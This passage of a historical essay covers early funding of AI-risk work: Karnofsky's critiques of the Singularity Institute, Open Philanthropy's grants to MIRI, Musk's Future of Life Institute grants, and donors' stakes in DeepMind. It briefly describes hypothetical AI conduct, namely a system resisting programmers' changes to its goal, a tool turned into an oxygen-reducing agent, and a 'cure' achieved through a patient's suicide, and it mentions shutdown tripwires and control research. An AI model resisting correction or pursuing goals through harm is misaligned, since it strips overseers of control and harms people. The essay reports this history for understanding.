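Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development that September, later complained that Karnofsky had interviewed the wrong person. Karnofsky's main source, Jasen Murray, ran the fellows program and, in Helm's view, knew nothing about the institute's financial needs. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had sent corrections to the notes. The remark about funding is therefore decent evidence of the institute's position at the time. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the institute's representatives had since implied they could use more money,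 but had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky put his doubts to Tallinn in a phone call on May 10, 2011. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn then corresponded by email until June 24.

In the published record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He also thought the institute had enough money for its current work. If it received more, he wanted it to develop safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

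Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn saw a double-digit percentage chance that an AI disaster would kill humanity, and said that people trying to defuse a bomb should not wait for a better moment. Amodei questioned the bomb comparison, saying that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they expected, and that the steps they associated with defusing it might set it off.

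Most of the emails were about what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky imagined a program that would do the same for any goal:

1. Work out from the user's request which outcomes the user would prefer.
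2. Predict the outcome of each possible action, using a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcomes and select the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action and its likely consequences to the user.

An agent would carry out the action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky argued that only the prediction step needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He saw no reason why such a calculation would seize resources or rewrite its own code.

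Tallinn replied that somebody could turn the adviser into an agent with a trivial extra program. The program would repeatedly ask which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Competing owners would also be under pressure to have their systems improve themselves. He did not trust the prediction step either, because a system working on a very hard question might do damage while looking for the answer.

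Karnofsky agreed that such a system would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. But he expected such a user to ignore research on Friendliness anyway, and he expected careful users to keep the system as an adviser.

Each man thought the other's view needed too many things to be true at once. Tallinn described Karnofsky as nearly certain that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view. He thought narrower AI tools would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also warned that splitting any prediction into enough conditions can make it look unlikely.

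That warning applied to both of them. Tallinn's case was easier to make, because a modest chance that somebody would build a dangerous agent was enough to justify research on the problem. But it didn't follow that the institute's research would make the agent any safer.

### The May 2012 critique

By then GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of charity, so the institute was no longer outside GiveWell's scope. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. GiveWell backed the decision, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

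Karnofsky first argued that even an AI built to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute believed it had an airtight argument that its design was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. He reasoned that the argument might contain a mistake or define safety wrongly, that the AI might misunderstand the world, and that nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

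Karnofsky then returned to the Google Maps example and distinguished a "tool", which reports its conclusions, from an "agent", which acts on them. A tool would let people inspect its reasoning and safely test a goal before giving it to an agent. He complained that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent, and thought this assumption encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

He also doubted that AI would jump from specialized abilities to general ones. He thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. He therefore thought the institute's work would probably have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would raise that risk.

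The second half of the critique concerned the organization. Karnofsky found that its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI theory. They seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He also cited the 2009 theft. He had found no statement in which Thiel endorsed Friendliness theory, and he suspected from watching Thiel at Summits that Thiel disagreed with it. Thiel later broke with the institute, which suggests that this suspicion was correct.

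He concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving it. He did not take this view to the extreme, because he thought the case for the institute having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did. He suggested that donors committed to the cause put money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna of Good Ventures were among those who commented on his draft, and all three were later connected to Open Philanthropy.

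### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, also read the draft. He generally agreed with the criticism of the institute's past competence. He thought Karnofsky was mistaken on other points, but admitted that the institute had not answered them clearly in writing.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser described reforms that had sped up since September 2011. For instance, the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

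Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. It survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser because donors had given it enough money to take such risks. One reader doubted that the institute had been looking for someone like Muehlhauser, and thought it had found him by chance.

Yudkowsky also replied at length to the argument about tools. He argued that a tool might recommend a protein as a cure for cancer, a claim that no human could check. Its designers would therefore have to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation, and a small mistake could be fatal. He borrowed a reader's example in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will soon die, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction is accurate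 and the disease is gone at no cost.

He therefore thought that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since the leading AI researchers who had considered the problem had not settled on tools as the answer. Much software already acted without human approval. For example, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

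A system administrator described the same tendency in his own work. Once a program answered questions reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since built chatbots that answer questions and agents that act on their own. This fits the administrator's experience better than Karnofsky's hope that people would keep AI as a tool until they were very confident it was safe. But Yudkowsky's reply gave little reason to think the institute could make an agent safe, so Karnofsky's first objection was still mostly convincing.

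Muehlhauser answered the complaint about the institute's achievements by pointing to Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter story and the Summit. Karnofsky knew of all three, and replied that the institute needed stronger evidence that it was impressive if it wanted credit for a broader mission.

### The 2016 grant to MIRI

MIRI later made some changes that addressed Karnofsky's complaints. It handed rationality training to a separate organization, sold the Summit and turned to full-time research. His critique may have helped, but the reforms had started before he published it. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he himself needed to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Muehlhauser was running small pilot projects to find out what worked.

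Karnofsky was also becoming more involved in the subject. In a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a category that includes disasters short of extinction (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, *Conversation on existential risk*, 2014). Open Philanthropy later said that its staff's informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually make it a focus area.

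In 2016, before deciding on its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI had chosen as particularly noteworthy. Most of them concerned how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics took part in the reviews. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

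The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, though one considered a paper on self-referential reasoning technically impressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that unless the reviewers had time for much more discussion, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

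Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget, and said it could have justified any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. It had several reasons to give something:

- The staff were unsure of their own assessment. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work.
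- MIRI had written in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want, as early as 2001. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this.
- MIRI had helped other useful researchers and projects get started, and might do so again.
- Its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made many mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment. Some avoided the subject for fear that others would associate them with MIRI.

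Open Philanthropy later made larger grants to MIRI, of $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020, according to Timelines Wiki. With the 2016 grant, the total is almost $12 million. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to renew its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for MIRI's research. The increase suggests that its opinion of MIRI improved, but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the research.

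### Whether the grants vindicated the early donors

Karnofsky was largely right about how the institute was run before Muehlhauser took over, as Muehlhauser acknowledged. The 2016 review also supported his doubts about the research, though it covered only recent work and the staff were tentative about how relevant that work was.

The donors have a stronger claim to have been right about the value of MIRI's early description of the problem. Tallinn had considered this the most important point in 2011, when he told Karnofsky about it, a year before the critique. In 2012 Karnofsky looked for commercial products, prizes and endorsements, none of which would have measured this contribution well. He was one of the three people whose opinions formed the basis of the 2016 decision, and by then he and his colleagues counted the early description as a reason to fund MIRI.

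This supports the donors only if AI risk is as serious as both sides believed, nobody else would have described the problem equally well soon afterwards, and the benefit outweighs the harm MIRI did by putting other researchers off. Open Philanthropy's later grants are weak evidence on these questions, because its staff already shared much of MIRI's outlook and several of them had known the institute for years.

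The donors' money also kept the institute going until it found better management. If everyone had followed Karnofsky's advice in 2012, the institute might have closed or shrunk just as it was improving. Donors who set their money aside could have chosen among more organizations after 2015, but by then larger funders had arrived and money was less scarce. How much they would have lost by waiting depends mainly on the value of MIRI's work in those three years, which Open Philanthropy found hard to judge even after its review.

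## Elon Musk's $10 million and the 2015 Future of Life Institute grants

Most of the money from earlier donors had gone to people who already thought advanced AI was dangerous. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, instead paid for a competition open to any researcher at a university or nonprofit. He promised FLI $10 million in January 2015, and less than six months later FLI had chosen 37 teams, most of them from ordinary university departments.

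### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

FLI was less than a year old when Musk made the gift. Jaan Tallinn and its other founders had introduced it in 2014 with a panel discussion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the benefits and risks of future technology. The actor Alan Alda moderated, and the speakers included the biologist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The founders worried about biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

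In January 2015 FLI's volunteers held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". They wanted researchers from universities and companies to identify work that would make AI more beneficial. FLI circulated an open letter there, with a longer document on research priorities. The letter's signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind.

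The letter argued that, after many years of trying to make AI work, researchers had succeeded well enough that they should now also study how to make it robust and beneficial. People could sign it without believing that AI might cause human extinction or that human-level AI was near. The signatures were evidence of wide support for safety research, but not of agreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom.

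FLI wanted what it called a "significant expansion in the definition of the field" of AI, which had until then studied techniques without regard to their purpose. It needed established AI researchers because only they could make that change. They also had technical skills that the existing groups mostly lacked, students who could continue the work, and influence over what government agencies funded. MIRI, one of those groups, had spent fifteen years outside the universities, and many academics still dismissed it.

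Tallinn offered these researchers a way to join without opposing their own work. He compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where engineers first maximize acceleration but must later also think about steering (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the trouble with the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues.

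According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the letter's wide support persuaded Musk to donate. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, adding that he agreed and was committing $10 million. FLI announced the gift on January 15. The letter was probably not his only reason, since he had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the previous August.

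### The call for proposals

FLI published its call within days. It offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years, starting on September 1, 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, also published the details.

Small groups of collaborators could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Larger teams could apply for centre grants of $500,000 to $2 million to set up AI policy research centres, though another version of the Future of Life Institute's call put the upper limit for centres at $1.5 million.

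The work had to make AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. It also accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones. This allowed computer scientists to apply without working on superintelligence. FLI suggested four kinds of question to them:

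- **Verification:** how to prove that a system meets its formal specification.
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.
- **Security:** how to stop unauthorized people from manipulating a system.
- **Control:** how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running.

Researchers in other fields could propose work on legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, jobs or education. FLI expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education. It promised to adjust these shares based on the quality of the applications.

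FLI wanted to support research that nobody else would pay for. It told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Universities could keep no more than 15 percent of a grant for general running costs.

### How FLI chose 37 teams

Applicants first sent a short summary, a draft budget and a CV by March 1. A panel assembled by FLI read these and planned to invite the best applicants around March 21 to submit a full proposal. Full proposals were due on May 17 and could run to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed them confidentially. A panel of scientists then ranked them and decided the awards in late June.

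Tegmark (2015) announced the results on July 1 in *And the winners are…*, after what he called a "grueling" review of almost 300 proposals. About one applicant in eight won a grant.

FLI ran all of this with volunteers and had no endowment. A donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money. FLI recommended grants, the fund paid the universities, and the researchers reported their progress to FLI. Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, did much of the administrative work.

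### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy had named AI risk a priority in March 2015, and it followed the competition closely from the start. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy contributed. Howie Lempel, a program officer, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and they concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the panel's meeting in June, Open Philanthropy's staff settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest.

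Staff valued the additional research. They also feared that good academics would lose interest in the subject if they were rejected from this competition, the first of its kind.

Open Philanthropy's contribution also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's gift. FLI could spend at most $6 million of the gift in this round, and had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Any project that lasted only one or two years would leave money unused. For example, if one-year projects took $500,000 of the first year's $2 million, FLI would have only $1.5 million in costs to cover in each of the next two years, and $1 million of the $6 million would go unspent. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for shorter projects, and Lempel helped spread the budgets of about ten other projects over three years.

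Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money and had a noticeable influence on the results. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that seemed unlikely to reach the second round without his support. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants, while the later panel rejected at least four others.

Open Philanthropy had personal ties to many of the people it was funding. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had worked for FHI or held associate positions there. Both of MIRI's proposals succeeded, and its executive director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and judged that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety. Its judgment is useful but not independent, because its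 staff and adviser had helped run the process.

Staff also criticized FLI. They found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's estimate had suggested, and thought that FLI's need to raise money from them had discouraged it from pointing out problems. FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call had said project grants would start at about that amount. Some applicants considered withdrawing because the proposals were long and the grants small. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and staff suspected that this was partly why deep learning was somewhat underrepresented among the winners.

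### Reconciling the sums

Reports of the programme mention at least five different totals, most of which are compatible.

| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's whole gift |
| $6 million | The part of his gift available for the 2015 round |
| About $7 million | That $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, or $7,186,000 |
| About $11 million | Musk's whole gift plus Open Philanthropy's contribution |
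| $6.5 million | FLI's later figure for the amount it awarded in 2015 |

Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) correctly credited both donors. Fortune (2015) treated the entire $7 million as part of Musk's $10 million. That would have left $3 million for later rounds, but FLI said $4 million remained.

The $6.5 million figure is harder to explain, since it is almost $700,000 below the combined contributions. Some of Musk's money may have gone unspent because of the yearly limit, or some teams may have received less than FLI first recommended.

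### Who received the grants

FLI lists 32 research projects, one centre, and four grants for conferences and education. The projects often cross disciplines, so the division below is approximate.

| Subject | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, secure or explainable systems | 9 | Detecting when a system faces an unfamiliar situation; proving that software meets its specification |
| Human values and ethics in AI | 7 | Learning what people want by observing their choices |
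| Control of advanced or self-modifying systems | 6 | Designing a system that doesn't resist correction |
| Economics, law, weapons and research ethics | 6 | Liability for harm by autonomous systems; trading algorithms |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | When human-level AI might arrive; which safety work to fund first |
| AI policy centre | 1 | The Oxford–Cambridge centre |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Workshops for AI students; a summer programme for gifted high-school students |

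At least 22 of the 32 projects were technical. The centre received between 21 and 23 percent of the money, close to the 20 percent FLI had expected to spend on policy. The conference and education grants totalled $448,807, or 6 to 7 percent, less than half the share FLI had expected.

Twenty-six of the project grants went to people at universities or academic institutes, including four at Stanford and others in Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Australia. The remaining six project grants went to nonprofits, including MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Theiss Research, which administers grants for independent researchers.

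Groups that already worked on AI risk received a larger share of the money than of the grants. The centre, the two MIRI awards, and the grants for the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme came to almost exactly $2 million, between 28 and 31 percent of the total.

Most project grants were small. Excluding the grants for the centre, conferences and education, the average project received between $142,000 and $164,000 over its duration, depending on whether the total was $6.5 million or $7.2 million. Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley had the largest budget. The smallest grant, $20,000, paid Kaj Sotala to study whether AI systems could learn moral concepts the way humans do.

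### The Oxford–Cambridge centre

Bostrom received $1.5 million for the Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which FHI would run jointly with Cambridge. It was the only centre grant, and more than four times the size of any project grant. It gave FHI money specifically for AI.

Bostrom proposed to develop policies that governments and companies could adopt before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. He argued that policy had often lagged behind past technologies such as nuclear fission, and that some safety strategies might take decades to carry out. In the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he named two sources of danger, "bad actors" such as irresponsible governments and the unprecedented capability of the technology itself. Open Philanthropy had faulted FHI for paying too little attention to deliberate misuse, which this proposal explicitly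 covered.

FHI's AI governance researchers later studied many of the same questions, but it is unclear how much of their work grew out of this grant.

### Percy Liang's work on predictable failures

Percy Liang, an assistant professor at Stanford, received $255,160 for a machine-learning project, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016). Liang started from a weakness in the usual method, in which engineers train a system on examples and then test it on similar ones. A self-driving car may do very well on such a test and still fail during a natural disaster, because nothing in the examples resembled one. It may also match the recorded behaviour of human drivers without capturing why they acted as they did.

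The greatest danger is that the system usually can't detect when its assumptions no longer hold, so it keeps acting confidently. Liang wanted to develop theory and methods for detecting these failures. The problem applies equally to current products and much more powerful systems, so it was a good example of the near-term work FLI hoped would have long-term value.

By mid-2016 Liang had presented two papers at a workshop on making machine learning understandable to humans. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy gave him $1,337,600 over four years, more than five times his FLI grant (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*).

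### MIRI's project and two related grants

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*. Spread over three years, this was about $83,000 a year, less than a tenth of MIRI's budget.

Fallenstein planned to study small mathematical models of problems that might arise with very capable systems. One problem was that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop its programmers from changing that goal, because it would then no longer achieve the original one. MIRI called a system without this incentive "corrigible" and wanted to improve its models of such a system. Another problem was that programmers might define a goal using one description of the world, but the system might later learn a better description that no longer contains the objects they had in mind. The system would then need a way to work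 out what the original goal referred to.

FLI also funded Ramana Kumar at Cambridge to build working software for a related MIRI problem. The problem concerns a system that accepts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version acts safely. The new version also relies on proofs, so the old one must establish that whatever the new one proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency, so the old version can't fully justify relying on a successor that reasons in the same way. Researchers had found partial solutions on paper, and Kumar wanted to test them in a simple program.

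Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, received a grant for his proposal to let a system make many tiny, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported. He argued that mathematical proofs could not guarantee much about a real machine because they relied on unrealistic assumptions and ran into paradoxes. Critics could reply that a dangerous change might pass every test until the system was powerful enough to do harm. FLI also funded work on the proof-based approach, and supporting both was sensible when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like.

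MIRI's other grant supported AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project to forecast the arrival and effects of human-level AI. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported receiving $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI, which together would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

### Two projects on the economy

Michael Webb of Stanford wanted to calculate how governments should set taxes and subsidies over time to leave people best off as machines take over more work. In his account, if automation leaves many people without an income, governments must tax the remaining workers more heavily to support them. But heavier taxes discourage the human effort that technological progress still depends on.

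Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied financial markets, which algorithms already dominated. Programs were trading many assets much faster than humans could react, and nobody understood well how this affected market stability. Wellman planned to simulate markets full of these programs, look for weaknesses that a program could exploit, and test rules that might prevent a crash from spreading.

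Neither project required anyone to accept that AI could cause extinction. Wellman still presented his work in June 2016 at a colloquium that MIRI and FHI ran in Berkeley. Steunebrink took part in the same series, as did Francesca Rossi, another grant holder and the president of a leading international AI conference.

### Later careers and larger grants

Russell's project aimed to teach AI systems what people want by watching what they do. But human behaviour is a poor guide to human wishes. As Russell pointed out in his proposal, people's failure so far to cure cancer doesn't mean they don't care about it. A system therefore has to account for people's limited abilities when it interprets their actions.

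Between November 2015 and June 2016, Russell took part in more than fifteen talks and panels, mostly about the future of AI. His audiences included the World Economic Forum and two US intelligence bodies. Open Philanthropy then committed $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, directed by Russell. The grant was almost as large as Musk's contribution to the entire 2015 round.

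After helping run the competition, Dewey moved to Open Philanthropy and took charge of its grants on AI risk. Two of the researchers who received small grants, Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang, later worked at OpenAI on training language models to do what people want. Their grants had been for closely related questions. Christiano had proposed training a system to act as its human operator would have wanted if the operator had been involved, and Ouyang had studied how a computer could infer what a user meant from a few examples.

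The grants did not necessarily lead to these careers. Russell's textbook mentioned Friendly AI in 2009, six years before FLI's competition, and Christiano was already part of the small community working on the subject.

### The second half of Musk's gift

FLI kept the other $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. It held its second competition in 2018, on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and awarded about $2 million to ten teams. The subject was narrower than in 2015 and left less room for work on existing technology.

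As far as its published grants show, Open Philanthropy did not add to the research money this time, but it supported FLI itself. It gave $100,000 for general expenses after the first round, though it expressed some reservations about FLI's plans. According to Open Philanthropy, a later $100,000 grant went mainly towards running a new call for technical proposals, probably the 2018 competition.

The two rounds account for at most about $8 million of Musk's $10 million. What FLI did with the rest is unclear.

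### What Open Philanthropy found after eighteen months

The fullest assessment of the 2015 round is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By then, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grant holders had organized or attended. Open Philanthropy used these numbers as a rough measure of how many researchers had encountered the subject. They are weak evidence of whether the research made AI safer, especially since the workshop count includes events that grant holders only attended.

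Dewey judged the projects individually but with low confidence, because he had not examined them in depth. He thought four of the 37 were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and he thought they were unlikely to have happened without the competition.

Dewey was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway and which Open Philanthropy was unlikely to have funded. Eight grants had gone to people or organizations in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without them. Dewey had a reason to judge the competition kindly because he had helped administer it, but a success rate of about one-third is not clearly a favorable result.

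About eight of the winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the contribution was worth the money but was less sure it was worth his time.

The assessment also raised the concern that some academics might describe their existing research as AI safety to get a grant, then carry on as before. FLI had tried to prevent this by asking for work that conventional funders would not support, but it had also invited near-term projects, where new safety work is hardest to tell apart from existing research. The small grants made the problem worse. Many of the three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost, so a professor could add a question to an existing project but could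 hardly start a new laboratory.

Musk's terms required FLI to pay multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for researchers to plan, hire people, and get approval from their universities.

### Did the gift make AI safety respectable?

The strongest evidence that it did comes from the people who accepted the money. Thomas Dietterich, who led the main US association for AI research and doubted the runaway scenario, still took a grant to study how systems can act cautiously when they meet something their designers never anticipated. In February 2016 he gave his presidential address in Phoenix on making AI robust, and he listed the speech among his activities under the grant. Manuela Veloso, a former president of the same association, won a grant to make robots explain their decisions.

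But much of this respectability came before the money. Leading researchers had signed the open letter before FLI announced Musk's gift, and their support was one of his reasons for making it. An NSF program director later contacted Russell, apparently in part because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the agency to include language similar to FLI's in one of its calls for research. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had contributed to this. It suspected a connection between the grant competition and DARPA's program on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

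Bostrom's book was an even earlier cause, and it probably influenced Musk. It did less to persuade AI researchers, as the reception of Bostrom's talk at the same Phoenix conference showed. By 2016 researchers could work on making AI reliable without embarrassment, but many still disliked talk of superintelligence and extinction. FLI's grants had helped work on reliability much more than work on superintelligence and extinction.

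Progress in deep learning probably mattered most in the long run. It made powerful AI seem closer, especially after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and it gave researchers real systems whose failures they could study. Fuxin Li, who held one of the few grants on deep learning, wanted to understand why imperceptible changes to an image could make a network misidentify it. Any machine-learning researcher could run experiments on such faults. DeepMind, Google and OpenAI also started funding their own safety research, and they would have had reasons to do so without FLI.

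The grants added more than $2 million a year to a very small field, about as much as MIRI and FHI had been spending together, and most of it went to people outside both organizations. They also gave Open Philanthropy a group of academics it could support later, although its staff had helped choose some of them and might have found Russell and Liang anyway. Open Philanthropy thought its own contribution had made only a small difference to the programme's wider effects, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. The competition did depend on Musk's donation, since FLI had no other money for it at the start.

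## Donors who also invested in AI companies: DeepMind and OpenAI

Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk all funded work on the dangers of advanced AI, and all three also invested in DeepMind, a London company that set out to build it. Musk and Thiel then backed OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. People in the field have since asked whether backing these labs did more to hasten the danger than the donors' gifts for work on AI risk did to reduce it.

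### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer turned neuroscientist, spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He argued that AI researchers should copy the broad methods the brain uses to process information, not its wiring. DeepMind's name first appeared in public in the corner of his opening slide. He officially founded the company that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

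Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that the talk was a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the conference because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded it.

DeepMind confirmed parts of this story in *The Podcast* (2019), where it listed the Summit talk as background material and said that Hassabis's love of chess had helped him get start-up funding. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a New York Times report, links the funding to a party at Thiel's home, where Hassabis told him that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. The party was probably connected with the Summit, since Thiel had hosted one for the conference in 2007.

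It is less certain who introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby gives an account in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about Hassabis. As millicosm summarizes it in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. This is compatible with Hodson's version, because Hassabis would still have needed an introduction after spending a year trying to meet Thiel.

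Neither account is ideal. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis refused him an interview. Mallaby did talk to Hassabis, so his version may come from someone who was there. DeepMind very probably got access to Thiel through the Summit, but the evidence for Yudkowsky's part is weaker.

### Three stakes in DeepMind

Hodson reports that DeepMind initially raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million (roughly $2.2 million). Thiel's contribution was larger than all the donations MIRI lists from the Thiel Foundation combined.

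Thiel may not have supplied all the money himself. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) credits Luke Nosek, another backer of the Singularity Institute, with championing the investment at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, when most people considered AI a dead end. If Founders Fund made the investment, the firm's other investors supplied some of the money and received some of the profit.

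At the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, not that robots would rise up. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, and Hodson puts the return for Thiel and other early investors at 5,000 percent. If that applied to the whole £1.4 million, the stake would have grown to about £71 million, or nearly $120 million.

Tallinn invested later and held far less. In the online exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he called that claim "moderately misleading". He explained that he took no part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third. The fund ended up with about 1 percent of the company, which would have been worth about $6 million at the price Google paid. He was also an investor director of DeepMind, according to the introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020*.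 He probably learned more about the company's plans as a director than he would have from a 1 percent stake alone.

Tallinn said he invested to gain influence over safety. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care".

Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but the amount is unclear. In a June 2014 CNBC interview, which the LessWrong post *Elon Musk interested in AI safety* transcribes, he said he had put money into DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, mostly to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not to make a return. He thought that AI could turn out to be dangerous.

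According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Musk bragged about his investment in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself, though it was doubtful that he could have raised enough money without Thiel's support. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and Musk came to dislike him.

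### The safety terms of Google's purchase

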